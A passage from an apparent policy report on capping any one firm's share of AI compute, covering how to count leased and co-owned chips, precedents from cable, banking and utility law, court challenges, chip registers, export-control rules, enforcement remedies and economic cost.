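Shareholdings would further complicate the counting of chips. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic. Suppose each owned 12% of it and the law attributed all of a company's chips to any shareholder above 10%. The chips Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX would then also count towards Amazon's total, and Amazon's share of capacity would rise from 12.5% to 15.75%. Google's would rise from 25% to 30.75%. If the law instead attributed chips in proportion to shareholdings, Amazon's share would rise by only 0.4 percentage points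 and Google's by 0.7. The proportional rule is more accurate for a passive investor, but much too lenient for one that can direct the whole company with a minority of its shares.

Leases that can end quickly also cause problems if a cap counts chips only against the firm using them. Either side can cancel Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, which could move 300,000 H100e from Anthropic's total to SpaceX's. If SpaceX were near its cap, it might be unable to take back its own data centre without breaking the law. Counting leased chips against both firms from the start would avoid this, because SpaceX's total would stay the same when the lease ended.

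Double counting would also give labs a reason to stop renting. A lab that rents chips would use up its provider's allowance as well as its own, so a provider close to its cap would charge more or turn the lab away. A lab that bought its own chips would avoid this. More labs would then own their data centres, and no provider could cut them off if they tried to seize power.

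## Why have caps been struck down, waived or dropped?

Even if every firm obeys a cap, a court may strike it down, a regulator may waive it in a crisis, or a legislature may repeal it. An agency that chooses the number has to justify it with evidence and keep that evidence up to date, which has proved difficult. Courts hold Congress to a much easier test, so an AI cap would be safer in court if Congress set the percentage itself. A firm could still get past the cap through an exception for buying failing firms, as the largest American bank did with a limit on its deposits.

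### The 30% limit on cable companies

In the early 1990s, most American households that paid for television got it by cable, and the cable company decided which channels to carry. Congress feared that a large operator could ruin a new channel by refusing to carry it. A 1992 law required the FCC to limit how many subscribers one operator could serve, so that no operator or group acting jointly could "unfairly impede" the flow of programmes to viewers. The FCC set the limit at 30% the following year.

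The FCC later explained the number with a model of what a new channel needs to survive. Suppose a channel needs a fraction *m* of all subscribers, and reaches a fraction *p* of the subscribers of each company that agrees to carry it. The companies that accept it must then have *m*/*p* of all subscribers between them, which the FCC called the open field. If the channel has to survive being refused by the *k* largest operators, none of them may have more than:

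(1 − *m*/*p*) / *k*

In 1999 the FCC estimated that a cable channel needed to reach 20% of pay-TV subscribers to be viable, and that it would reach only half the subscribers of the operators willing to carry it. The channel therefore needed willing operators that together served 40% of subscribers. A cap of 60% per operator would have left that 40% available if one operator refused to carry the channel. The FCC assumed that two would refuse, so it set the cap at 30%.

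The D.C. Circuit's *Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001) rejected the assumption that two cable companies would refuse the same channel. The FCC had no evidence that companies had colluded against a channel or were likely to. It argued that collusion is less likely when there are more firms, but the judges replied that this is true for any number of firms, so it doesn't show where to set the limit. If two companies turned down a channel independently, they were not acting unfairly under the 1992 law. The FCC's own figures therefore supported a cap of 60% and no lower.

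The court also rejected a second limit, which barred an operator from filling more than 40% of its channels with programmes from companies it had a stake in. The judges wanted to know why 50% was too high and 30% too low, though they did not expect the FCC to prove that 40% was better than 39% or 41%. They concluded that the FCC had plucked the figure "out of thin air".

The FCC adopted the 30% subscriber limit again in *The Commission's Cable Horizontal and Vertical Ownership Limits* (2008), this time with a different calculation.

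| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | 80 million | 96 million |
| Share reached where a company carries the channel | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field | 40% | 70% |
| Refusals a channel must survive | 2 | 1 |
| Cap | 30% | 30% |

In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's limit on a cable operator's share of subscribers because the agency had left competition from satellite television out of most of its model. The court had told the FCC in 2001 to consider how satellite companies reduced cable operators' power, since customers can switch if their operator refuses a channel they want. By 2009 satellite companies served about a third of all subscribers, and almost half of their customers had previously had cable. The FCC said the effect of this competition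 was "quite difficult" to measure. The court replied that difficulty may justify simplifying a calculation, but not ignoring something so relevant. The judges also remarked, with some sarcasm, that the FCC had reached the same limit as before even though every input had changed, but they did not strike it down for that reason.

A regulator capping AI capacity would face the same problem, but sooner. Satellite's share of subscribers took about six years to rise from 18% to 33%, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 alone. If an agency spent two years writing a rule, it would have to defend that rule with data from a much smaller industry.

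Free-speech claims made the FCC's limit harder to defend. Cable operators choose programmes much as editors choose articles, and a limit on subscribers restricts how many people they can reach. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit upheld the 1992 law itself under intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a limit that does not depend on what anyone says must advance an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In 2001 the court applied the same test to the specific limit the FCC had set, so the FCC had to show that the harm was real rather than conjectural. In 2009 the court did not decide the constitutional claim. Courts sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while an agency repairs it, but the D.C. Circuit refused, partly because the limit would have kept restricting speech while the FCC made a third attempt to justify it.

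The FCC had also argued that more cable companies would make more independent choices about what to show. The D.C. Circuit doubted that every such increase would matter, and asked whether going from 100 possible combinations of companies to 101 could count as an important public interest. A cap meant to increase the number of large AI firms from five to six would raise a similar question, though an extra firm matters more when there are so few.

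After the 2009 ruling, the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, hinted that the agency might try again to set a cap, according to Next TV's *Court Rejects 30% Cap*. No cap was in force in 2014, when Comcast tried to buy Time Warner Cable. Comcast still planned to sell systems with about 3 million customers to keep its share at or below 30%, as Comcast executive David Cohen confirmed in answers to the Senate. It abandoned the $45.2 billion purchase the next year. According to the Justice Department's *Comcast Corporation Abandons Proposed Acquisition of Time Warner Cable*, officials feared that the merged company would become an unavoidable gatekeeper for services delivered over the internet. The old cap counted television subscribers, so it would have allowed this deal even though the danger had moved to broadband. A cap on chips could become outdated in the same way if a firm's power came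 to depend more on its models or data than on its chips.

### Ten per cent of the banking system

When Congress let banks expand across state lines in 1994, it barred regulators from approving an interstate purchase that would leave the buyer with more than 10% of the country's deposits. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act added a limit on liabilities, which are what a firm owes to depositors, lenders and others. Under the U.S. Code, a financial company may not take over another if its liabilities would then exceed 10% of the total for all financial companies at the end of the previous year. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2011), the group of regulators that Dodd–Frank created, said the limit was meant to promote financial stability and counter the belief that some institutions are too big to fail.

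Both limits apply only to acquisitions. A bank with 9% of deposits cannot buy one with 2%, but it can reach 11% by attracting customers, and keep growing. By 2014 JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all passed 10% of deposits (Fortune, 2023), partly through takeovers during the 2008 crisis. The limit still essentially stopped the three from buying rival lenders for a decade.

A rule like this would miss most growth in AI. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, mainly by renting more capacity. Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre would probably have escaped too, because Anthropic did not take over the company that owned it. Share caps can put a firm in breach simply because its rivals have shrunk, but the banking rules avoid this problem because regulators apply them only when a firm makes an acquisition.

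The deposit limit has an exception for failing banks, and JPMorgan used it in 2023. First Republic collapsed that spring, then the second-largest bank failure in US history. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, took it over and sold almost all of it to JPMorgan on 1 May, although JPMorgan was already over the 10% limit. The bank regulator that approved the deal reasoned that the sale would not increase risk to the financial system because it resolved a failed bank in an orderly way. Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, objected that JPMorgan had again evaded the limit.

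JPMorgan beat at least three smaller banks in the bidding for First Republic and had about 800 people examining the failed bank's books over one weekend, according to Eisen and Ackerman in *How Washington Got on Board With a Big-Bank Deal for First Republic*. The FDIC must generally choose the offer that costs its insurance fund least. A giant bank can often offer more and check the books faster, so the exception tends to favour the firms that the limit is meant to restrain.

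Americans for Financial Reform (2023), another campaign group, estimated that JPMorgan's bid added 800% to 1,400% more risk to the banking system than other reported bids. The estimate is based on a score that measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. Selling to a smaller bank might also have cost the insurance fund more. But the other bids show that JPMorgan was not the only possible buyer.

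### Would a failing AI firm get the same exception?

Wheeler warned in November 2026 that an AI bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Suppose a cloud company with 850,000 H100e, about as many as CoreWeave had at the end of 2025, went bankrupt under a 20% cap on ownership. Based on holdings at that date, Microsoft could take about 500,000 of its chips before reaching the cap, and Amazon or Meta could take them all without needing an exception. A 10% cap would rule out the four largest owners, but Oracle could still take them all.

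Pressure for a waiver would be much greater if several firms failed at once, because the companies with spare cash would probably be at their caps. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time, whether the big cloud companies stay profitable or the industry consolidates after a bust.

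Politicians who rule out public money might add to that pressure. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, wants Congress to make clear that taxpayers will not rescue the industry or its investors. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. If the government will not pay, a takeover by a capped firm may look like the cheapest option because it costs taxpayers nothing. Help could also take less obvious forms, such as loan guarantees. Asad Ramzanali told Tech Policy Press that OpenAI's finance chief had mentioned these, which drew a backlash.

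There is less reason to hurry with a failed AI firm than with a failed bank. Bank depositors need their money right away, and fear can spread to other banks. A bankrupt data centre company can keep its machines running under court protection while it sells them in lots to several buyers. The best argument for speed is that a collapsing lab might lose the staff who protect a dangerous model from theft. But the government could move the model to a secure custodian and sell the chips separately.

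A narrower exception could follow US antitrust policy on failing firms. US officials expect the merging companies to show that the weaker one is likely to fail, has little prospect of reorganising, and could not find a buyer that posed less danger to competition. An AI law could add a deadline for the rescuer to sell any chips above the cap. JPMorgan faced no such deadline when it bought First Republic, and it kept the bank's business.

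### The law that broke up the utilities

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 went much further than the bank limits by forcing companies to give up businesses they already owned. By then a few holding companies controlled much of America's electricity supply through pyramids, in which one company controlled another, which controlled a third. If control takes half the shares at each level, an investor can control a company five levels down with about 3% of the money invested in it (0.5⁵).

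The law required the SEC to limit each group, in general, to one connected utility system and to remove unnecessary layers of companies. It did not set a maximum market share. The companies argued that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce and taken their property. The Supreme Court rejected those arguments in two 1946 cases, *North American Co. v. SEC* and *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*. Congress had acted after long investigations, and companies could sell their holdings for fair value or distribute the shares to their own shareholders.

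Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Utilities and investors had lobbied for repeal for years, and the SEC itself had recommended it, with conditions, in 1995. Supporters of repeal argued that stronger regulators and new wholesale markets had made the law redundant, while consumer groups warned of another wave of mergers. The Act's success probably also weakened support for it, since few people remembered the pyramids it had removed.

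Lobbying has weakened other limits. Station owners lobbied hard in the 1990s before Congress removed one limit on television ownership and raised another, according to KEYT. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* finds that large firms gained ground in broadcasting, telephony and cable in the 30 years after a 1996 law meant to encourage competition in telecoms. The few firms restricted by a compute cap would have far more reason to lobby against it than any one customer would have to defend it.

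### What would an American AI cap face in court?

A US regulator would struggle to impose a compute cap under existing law. Antitrust law forbids certain conduct and mergers, but not size itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A limit on how many chips Google or Microsoft may own would almost certainly count as such a decision, so a cap would need a new statute.

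That statute would have to be precise. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference, though the FCC still lost its 2001 cable case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example to set a cap between 15% and 25%. But if the law didn't define "control" or "compute", a judge could overturn the regulator's definition.

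Agencies must still show that the evidence supports their rules. In July 2025, another federal appeals court struck down an FCC restriction on owning more than one of the top four television stations in an area (Eighth Circuit, 2025). According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates Portions of Local Television Ownership Rule*, the evidence showed that such combinations are not all alike. AI firms could similarly argue that a company using 20% of the world's chips to recommend videos does not pose the same threat as a frontier lab with the same share.

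An AI regulator could try to adapt the FCC's cable formula. Suppose a serious lab needs 8% of all compute, and the regulator wants to leave room for five such labs outside the largest firms. Those five need 40%, which leaves 60% for the largest firms. The cap is then 60% if the regulator is worried about one dominant firm, or 30% per firm if it is worried about two acting together. The regulator would need evidence for the 8%, the number of labs to leave room for, and the number of firms that might act together, and the 8% could change with each generation of models.

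Congress would avoid much of this by choosing the percentage itself, because the rule against arbitrary decisions applies only to agencies. It did not have to prove that 10% of deposits was a better limit than 12%. But Congress would also have to update the number, though less often for a share cap than for an absolute one.

If a court found that a cap burdened speech, even Congress would need evidence to justify it. An AI company could argue that a cap on chips limits how many people its model can answer, just as a cap on subscribers limited how many homes a cable operator could reach. It could also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. The government could reply that chips have many uses besides producing speech, and that the cap applies regardless of the content of a model's output. It could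 also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's national security concerns.

A cap would probably survive that test if Congress documented the danger well. But much of the case for a cap concerns coups that have not happened, and a judge might call that harm conjectural. Evidence that large firms were already keeping chips from their rivals would be easier to defend, but might justify only a looser cap.

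Property claims would depend mostly on what the law did to existing chips. A ban on further purchases takes nothing that a firm already owns. A forced sale is riskier for the government, especially if several firms had to sell millions of chips at once and prices collapsed. A longer deadline would reduce that problem, but the chips would lose value in the meantime. The 1946 rulings suggest that the law could instead let a firm give its shareholders stock in a new company that owns the surplus chips. That would preserve the shareholders' wealth, but the new company might not be independent.

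### How EU law differs

EU competition law also targets abuse of a dominant position rather than size itself, so a European cap would need new legislation. The EU's courts would ask whether the cap was proportionate to its aim and respected companies' rights to property and to conduct a business. Free speech arguments would probably matter less than in the United States. The EU's Digital Markets Act already regulates some large technology firms by size, but it mostly restricts what they do and leaves them free to grow.

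European merger rules could miss important AI deals because they depend mainly on turnover. A deal normally requires approval only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million in EU-wide turnover (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose annual revenue is only $150 million. Nvidia is also challenging the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, and a ruling is due in December 2026. A threshold based on compute would catch a firm with many chips and few sales, but it would not have caught Hugging Face if that company's importance lies in distributing models rather than running them.

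## Could a regulator detect a breach of an AI cap?

A regulator could probably detect a large breach within months if chipmakers, cloud companies and AI firms all had to report to it. It would have more trouble policing firms close to the limit, or firms that use chips they don't own. Proving a breach could also take so long that the firm grows several times larger in the meantime. Enforcing a cap would require a register of chips, knowledge of who runs them, a common unit for measuring capacity, a test of control and a quick remedy. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, have included versions of most of these, but mainly for chips that leave the United States.

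### Counting the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why large AI data centres are easier to count than most business assets. Unlike software, chips are physical objects, and one user's work on a chip leaves less capacity for others. Developers run the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

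One of the paper's suggestions is an international register to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of chips. Each chip might carry a unique identifier. A regulator could then compare what suppliers had delivered with what each firm declared. If Nvidia reported selling a firm 500,000 chips and the firm declared 450,000, the firm would have to show that it had resold, scrapped or lost the other 50,000.

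Power use offers a rougher check. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity for every H100e at the end of 2025, so 100,000 hidden H100e would need about 110 megawatts (MW), which is as much as a typical hyperscale data centre uses and hard to hide from the electricity company. But the newest chips do several times as much work per watt as older ones, so a regulator that knew only a site's power use couldn't tell 100,000 H100e from 300,000. Satellite images have a similar weakness, because most large data centres contain ordinary computers rather than AI chips.

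New chips are also much easier to track than chips already sold, as *The Closing Window* points out. This matters less while the industry grows quickly, because older chips become a shrinking share of the total. If the world's stock triples each year, a register that recorded only new chips would cover two-thirds of the stock after one year and eight-ninths after two.

Governments have built little of this, though the technology is not the main obstacle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates shipment tracking and data centre inspections as highly ready, meaning that neither faces a technological hurdle. An October 2023 executive order required US companies with large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Without compulsory reports, a regulator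 would have to rely on outside estimates like Epoch AI's, whose ranges are too wide to prove that a firm near the limit had crossed it.

A complete register would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Sastry and colleagues warn that it would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that staff who left the regulator for an AI firm could take its rivals' secrets with them. A president who wanted to use troops to seize the country's AI capacity could also use the register to find it.

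### What cloud companies know

A register of owners does not show who is using the chips, but cloud companies already know much of this, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Their billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is running let them measure how much compute a customer uses, and they could probably learn to distinguish a large training run from inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

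To enforce a cap on total use, a regulator needs only the customer's identity and a count of chip-hours. A customer billed for 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month has used an average of 1 million chips. But if the customer rents from three cloud companies, none of them knows its total, so the regulator would have to add up the bills. The regulator would also have to know when two customers were really the same firm. The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, but a domestic cap would require them for American customers too.

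A cap on deployment capacity alone would be harder to check, because the regulator would also need to know what the chips were doing. Sastry and colleagues note that serving customers requires constant internet traffic, whereas training usually draws on data stored on site. But a lab that ran a million agents on its own research might produce little outside traffic, so its inference could look like training to a regulator who saw only network traffic.

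A cap would also bind the largest cloud companies, so Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by treating its computing as internal. Suppliers' records would provide a check even on Google's TPUs, because other companies manufacture those chips.

### A common unit

Export law already has a unit for adding up the performance of different chips. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tells exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment and calls the sum aggregate TPP.

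American officials have used TPP to set a share. Under a January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, an exporter must show that the total TPP it sends there will not exceed 50% of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. China can therefore receive at most a third of the two combined. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chips' capabilities, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A cap could use the same unit and tests, though TPP, like H100e, measures only rated speed.

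A share cap also needs an up-to-date total, which is harder to provide than a unit of measurement. Firms have to know their limit before they order chips, so the regulator would probably publish a total and use it until the next update. If the world's stock tripled each year and the regulator updated the total every six months, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.73 between updates. A firm with exactly 20% of the published total would then have only 11.5% of the real total just before the next update. Monthly updates would reduce the error but require much more frequent reporting.

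### The AI Diffusion rule

The nearest legal precedent for a compute cap is the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. BIS explained in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted foreign companies to benefit from American AI, but feared that chips sent abroad would reach China. The rule therefore required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Most other countries had a quota, and once a country had used it up, BIS would normally refuse further applications.

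Large, trusted companies could get a single authorisation, called Universal Validated End User status, to build data centres across much of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to limit where they put their computing power. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives the percentages:

| Share of the company's own AI computing power | Limit |
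|---|---|
| In the United States and certain allied countries | At least 75% |
| In any one other country | At most 7% |
| In the United States, for American companies | At least 50% |

An American company with 4 million H100e would have had to keep at least 2 million in the United States. It could have put up to 1 million outside the United States and the allied countries, but no more than 280,000 in any one of those other countries. To put 560,000 in one of them, it would have needed 8 million in total.

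These limits applied to shares of a company's own compute, not to its share of a country's compute, so they did not restrict the company's size. They would have been much easier to check than a share cap, because BIS would have needed only one company's records rather than every company's.

Another part of the rule came closer to a per-firm cap. It set an absolute limit on how much data-centre capacity a company with the narrower National Validated End User status could install in each country under its authorisation.

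The reporting duties were the most useful part for anyone designing a cap. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required an authorised company to account for its chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. The report had to cover chips the company had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or resold, and chips that had arrived but were not yet in use. The company had to keep its records for five years and let BIS audit them. Universal holders also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could respond to a breach by withdrawing a company's status worldwide or refusing it more chips.

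For the location limits, BIS counted only chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so under a cap, the same reports would also need to cover leased chips.

The rule shows that officials can write detailed limits and reporting duties for AI chips, but it provides no evidence on whether companies would have reported honestly. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury's account of a congressional watchdog's review. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security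 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded the old rule only in November 2026.

### Affiliates and remote users

Export officials have also had to decide when one company counts as part of another. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company in which they hold at least 50%. *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains that the stakes are added together, so a company would be covered if two blacklisted firms each owned 30% of it. That November, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension.

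BIS applies a different test to Chinese companies, based on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. In guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of such companies. The guidance followed reports that Chinese AI companies might have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported that the opening appeared after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, although a BIS spokesperson said the licence requirement dated from 2023. Chips can evidently get past a limit, even if nobody hides them, when buyers and officials disagree about which companies it covers.

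In June 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned that once the Diffusion rule was gone, no US export control would stop owners of lawfully bought chips from renting them to AI developers in China.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

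The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 750 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing between linked sites. The licence requirement can also apply if someone later uses the chips for a different purpose.

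Of the rules in force, the November rule comes closest to a limit on use that applies to the company behind a lease or subsidiary. It is so new that we don't yet know whether exporters can apply it. It also exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts, and a cap with the same exemption would leave out many of Meta's chips.

### Would firms smuggle chips past a cap?

Records can fail badly once chips are resold, as smuggling shows. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, or 1.5% to 8% of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so even careful outsiders do not know how much was smuggled. *The Closing Window* notes that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that a regulator would use to find them.

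A large American company would find it much harder to hide chips than a smuggler would. A firm at a 20% cap that wanted one more percentage point of a 20-million-chip total would need about 200,000 extra H100e and about 220 MW to power them. The chips would cost about $3 billion at the price implied by Anthropic's order for TPUs. The firm would have to conceal them from its auditors, lenders and electricity suppliers, and trust its engineers not to tell anyone. Smugglers can sell a few hundred chips at a time to buyers beyond the reach of American courts, but so few chips would hardly help a capped firm, which also has assets at home that a court can seize.

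Such a firm would be more likely to use affiliates, loans or foreign leases. These arrangements leave plenty of records, but the regulator would have to argue about what the records meant. Smuggling would matter more if a cap covered foreign chips, since the firm could rent computing from an operator abroad that had never declared its equipment.

Engineers may eventually help regulators by designing chips that can confirm their own location or keep a secure record of how much work they have done. Barnett and colleagues rate location tracking built into chips as having low readiness, meaning it has no working prototype. A cap on the largest firms does not depend on such tracking, because inspectors can visit a few hundred large data centres and count the equipment.

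### How much could a firm grow before a ruling?

Caps have often taken years to enforce. The dispute over Dish's partners in the 2014 spectrum auction was still in court in 2022. The FCC proposed a fine over Nexstar's control of WPIX more than three years after Mission Broadcasting bought the station. An AI firm's capacity can grow several-fold in that time. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

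Suppose a lab reaches a 20% cap and keeps growing at that pace while the world's total triples each year. After *t* years, its share is:

20% × (4/3)*ᵗ*

| Time until the regulator acts | Comparable period | Lab's share by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Time to get a licence under the November 2026 rule | 21% |
| 6 months | Gap between reports under the Diffusion rule | 23% |
| 3 years | Slightly less than the WPIX case took | 47% |

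If a regulator waited for a final ruling before trying to undo the effects of a breach, the market would have changed greatly since the breach occurred.

Reports every six months would also be too slow for firms near the limit. At these growth rates, any lab with more than about 17% could pass 20% before its next report. The regulator could require monthly reports from firms above 15%, or make them ask permission before signing a large lease or order. Merger law similarly requires companies to report big takeovers before completing them.

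### Stopping a firm that is over the limit

Fines are the simplest remedy, but they would have to be very large. At the revenue and cost per megawatt that Dylan Patel gives for Anthropic, a lab with 100 MW above its cap could gain as much as $3.5–4 billion a year. If the lab thought it had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $7–8 billion for each year of the breach to make cheating unprofitable. By comparison, the FCC proposed a fine of $1.2 million for Nexstar. A fine would also do little to deter an executive who planned to seize power and never pay the fine.

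Stopping deliveries would work better while the industry is growing fast. The regulator would tell a few chipmakers not to supply a firm above its cap, and tell cloud companies not to rent it more capacity. If the firm has *F* chips, its rivals have *R*, the cap is *s* and the rivals' stock multiplies by *g* each year, the firm will be back at its limit after this many years:

ln[*F*(1 − *s*) / (*sR*)] / ln *g*

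If a firm with 5 million of 20 million H100e added no more chips, its share would fall from 25% to 20% in about three months with rivals' stock tripling each year, or in 19 months with rivals' stock growing by 20% a year. The firm would keep all its chips in the meantime, so this remedy suits a small breach better than an emergency.

Export officials already prefer to threaten to block future deliveries rather than take away working chips. BIS's May 2026 guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they had already installed, but Holland & Knight (2026) observed that it did not define "bona fide". Under the November rule, data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face future export restrictions. Congress would have to give BIS or another agency similar power over sales within the United States.

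*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares checks before a chip sale to payroll tax, which employers deduct before workers receive their wages. The paper, one of whose authors works for the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a way to pause dangerous training runs, but the comparison also applies to a cap. A regulator that approves large deliveries in advance does not have to recover chips from a firm that is already using them.

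For a larger or deliberate breach, the regulator could order the firm to sublet its surplus capacity. This would be easier if the firm rents its chips, because its cloud company could reassign them to other customers, perhaps within days. Heim and colleagues list restricting a customer's access as one way cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. The order would have to come from the regulator or a court, since a cloud company might otherwise cut off a lab that competes with its own. It would also have to give the lab's customers, such as hospitals, time to switch services.

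A firm that owns its data centres would be harder to deal with. A court could appoint a trustee to rent out the surplus chips, but the firm would keep physical control of them, as in a virtual sale. To prevent that, the government would need its own staff on site or the power to force a sale. Either would be slower and more intrusive than refusing the delivery that would have taken the firm over its cap.

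## Is a cap worth its cost compared with other rules?

A loose cap on each firm's share of AI compute would probably cost the economy little, provided rivals took the chips the capped firm couldn't have. A tight cap, or one that left chips unbuilt, could cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Some other rules are cheaper and quicker to adopt, but most of them let a firm hold as much compute as it can pay for, so they are not substitutes for a cap.

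### Moved chips and missing chips

A chip that moves from one firm to another goes on working, so the economy loses only the difference between what the two firms would do with it. If the capped firm cancels an order and nobody else takes it up, the economy loses everything the chip would have done, less the cost of making and running it. Let *v*₁ be the yearly value of a megawatt of computing to the capped firm, *v*₂ its value to a rival and *c* its cost. The losses per megawatt are:

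- *v*₁ − *v*₂ if the capacity moves to the rival
- *v*₁ − *c* if nobody builds it

A rival won't pay for capacity unless it expects *v*₂ to be at least *c*, so moving capacity to a rival should cost no more than leaving it unbuilt, and usually much less.

Patel's figures for Anthropic, $10–15 million in costs and up to $50 million in revenue per megawatt, allow a rough estimate of a cap's cost. If a cap makes Anthropic give up 1 GW and a rival that earns $30 million per megawatt (an invented figure) takes it over, revenue falls by $20 billion a year. If nobody builds the gigawatt, the economy loses $50 billion in revenue but saves $10–15 billion in costs, a net loss of $35–40 billion. If the rival takes three-quarters and nobody builds the rest, the loss is about $24 billion.

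The cost of a cap depends heavily on the percentage chosen. At the end of 2025, a 10% cap on use would have taken about 160,000 H100e, or roughly 175 MW, from OpenAI. Moving that capacity to a rival that earned $20 million less per megawatt would have cost $3.5 billion a year. A 5% cap would have taken nearly a million H100e from OpenAI, at a cost of about $22 billion a year, and would also have limited three other labs.

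Chips are more likely to go unbuilt in a slump, especially if the cap stops hyperscalers from committing to data centre projects that lenders are reluctant to finance without such commitments.

### Why revenue overstates the loss

Suppose a programmer pays Anthropic $100 a month for a service worth $130 to her. Under a cap, Anthropic lacks the capacity to serve her, so she pays a rival $90 for a service worth $115. Anthropic loses $100 in revenue, but if the two services cost the same to run, society loses only $15, the difference in what they are worth to her.

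Patel's $50 million is also a peak figure for one firm, and a firm that has to shrink will drop its least valuable work first. Some of the revenue may come from scarcity. When there are too few chips to serve everyone who wants the best model, its owner can charge more, and the extra money is a transfer from customers rather than a gain to society.

Revenue also understates the loss because chips used for research earn nothing until the next model goes on sale, and many customers would pay more than they are charged. Still, $20 billion probably overstates the social cost of moving a gigawatt between two good labs.

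A cap that really reduced the risk of a coup would be worth even $20 billion a year. Suppose a coup by an AI company would do as much harm as losing ten years of American output, or about $300 trillion. The cap would then pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a coup by 1 in 15,000. The case for a cap therefore depends less on its economic cost than on whether it lowers the total risk from coups and AI takeover, and whether a cheaper rule would lower it as much.

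### Economies of scale

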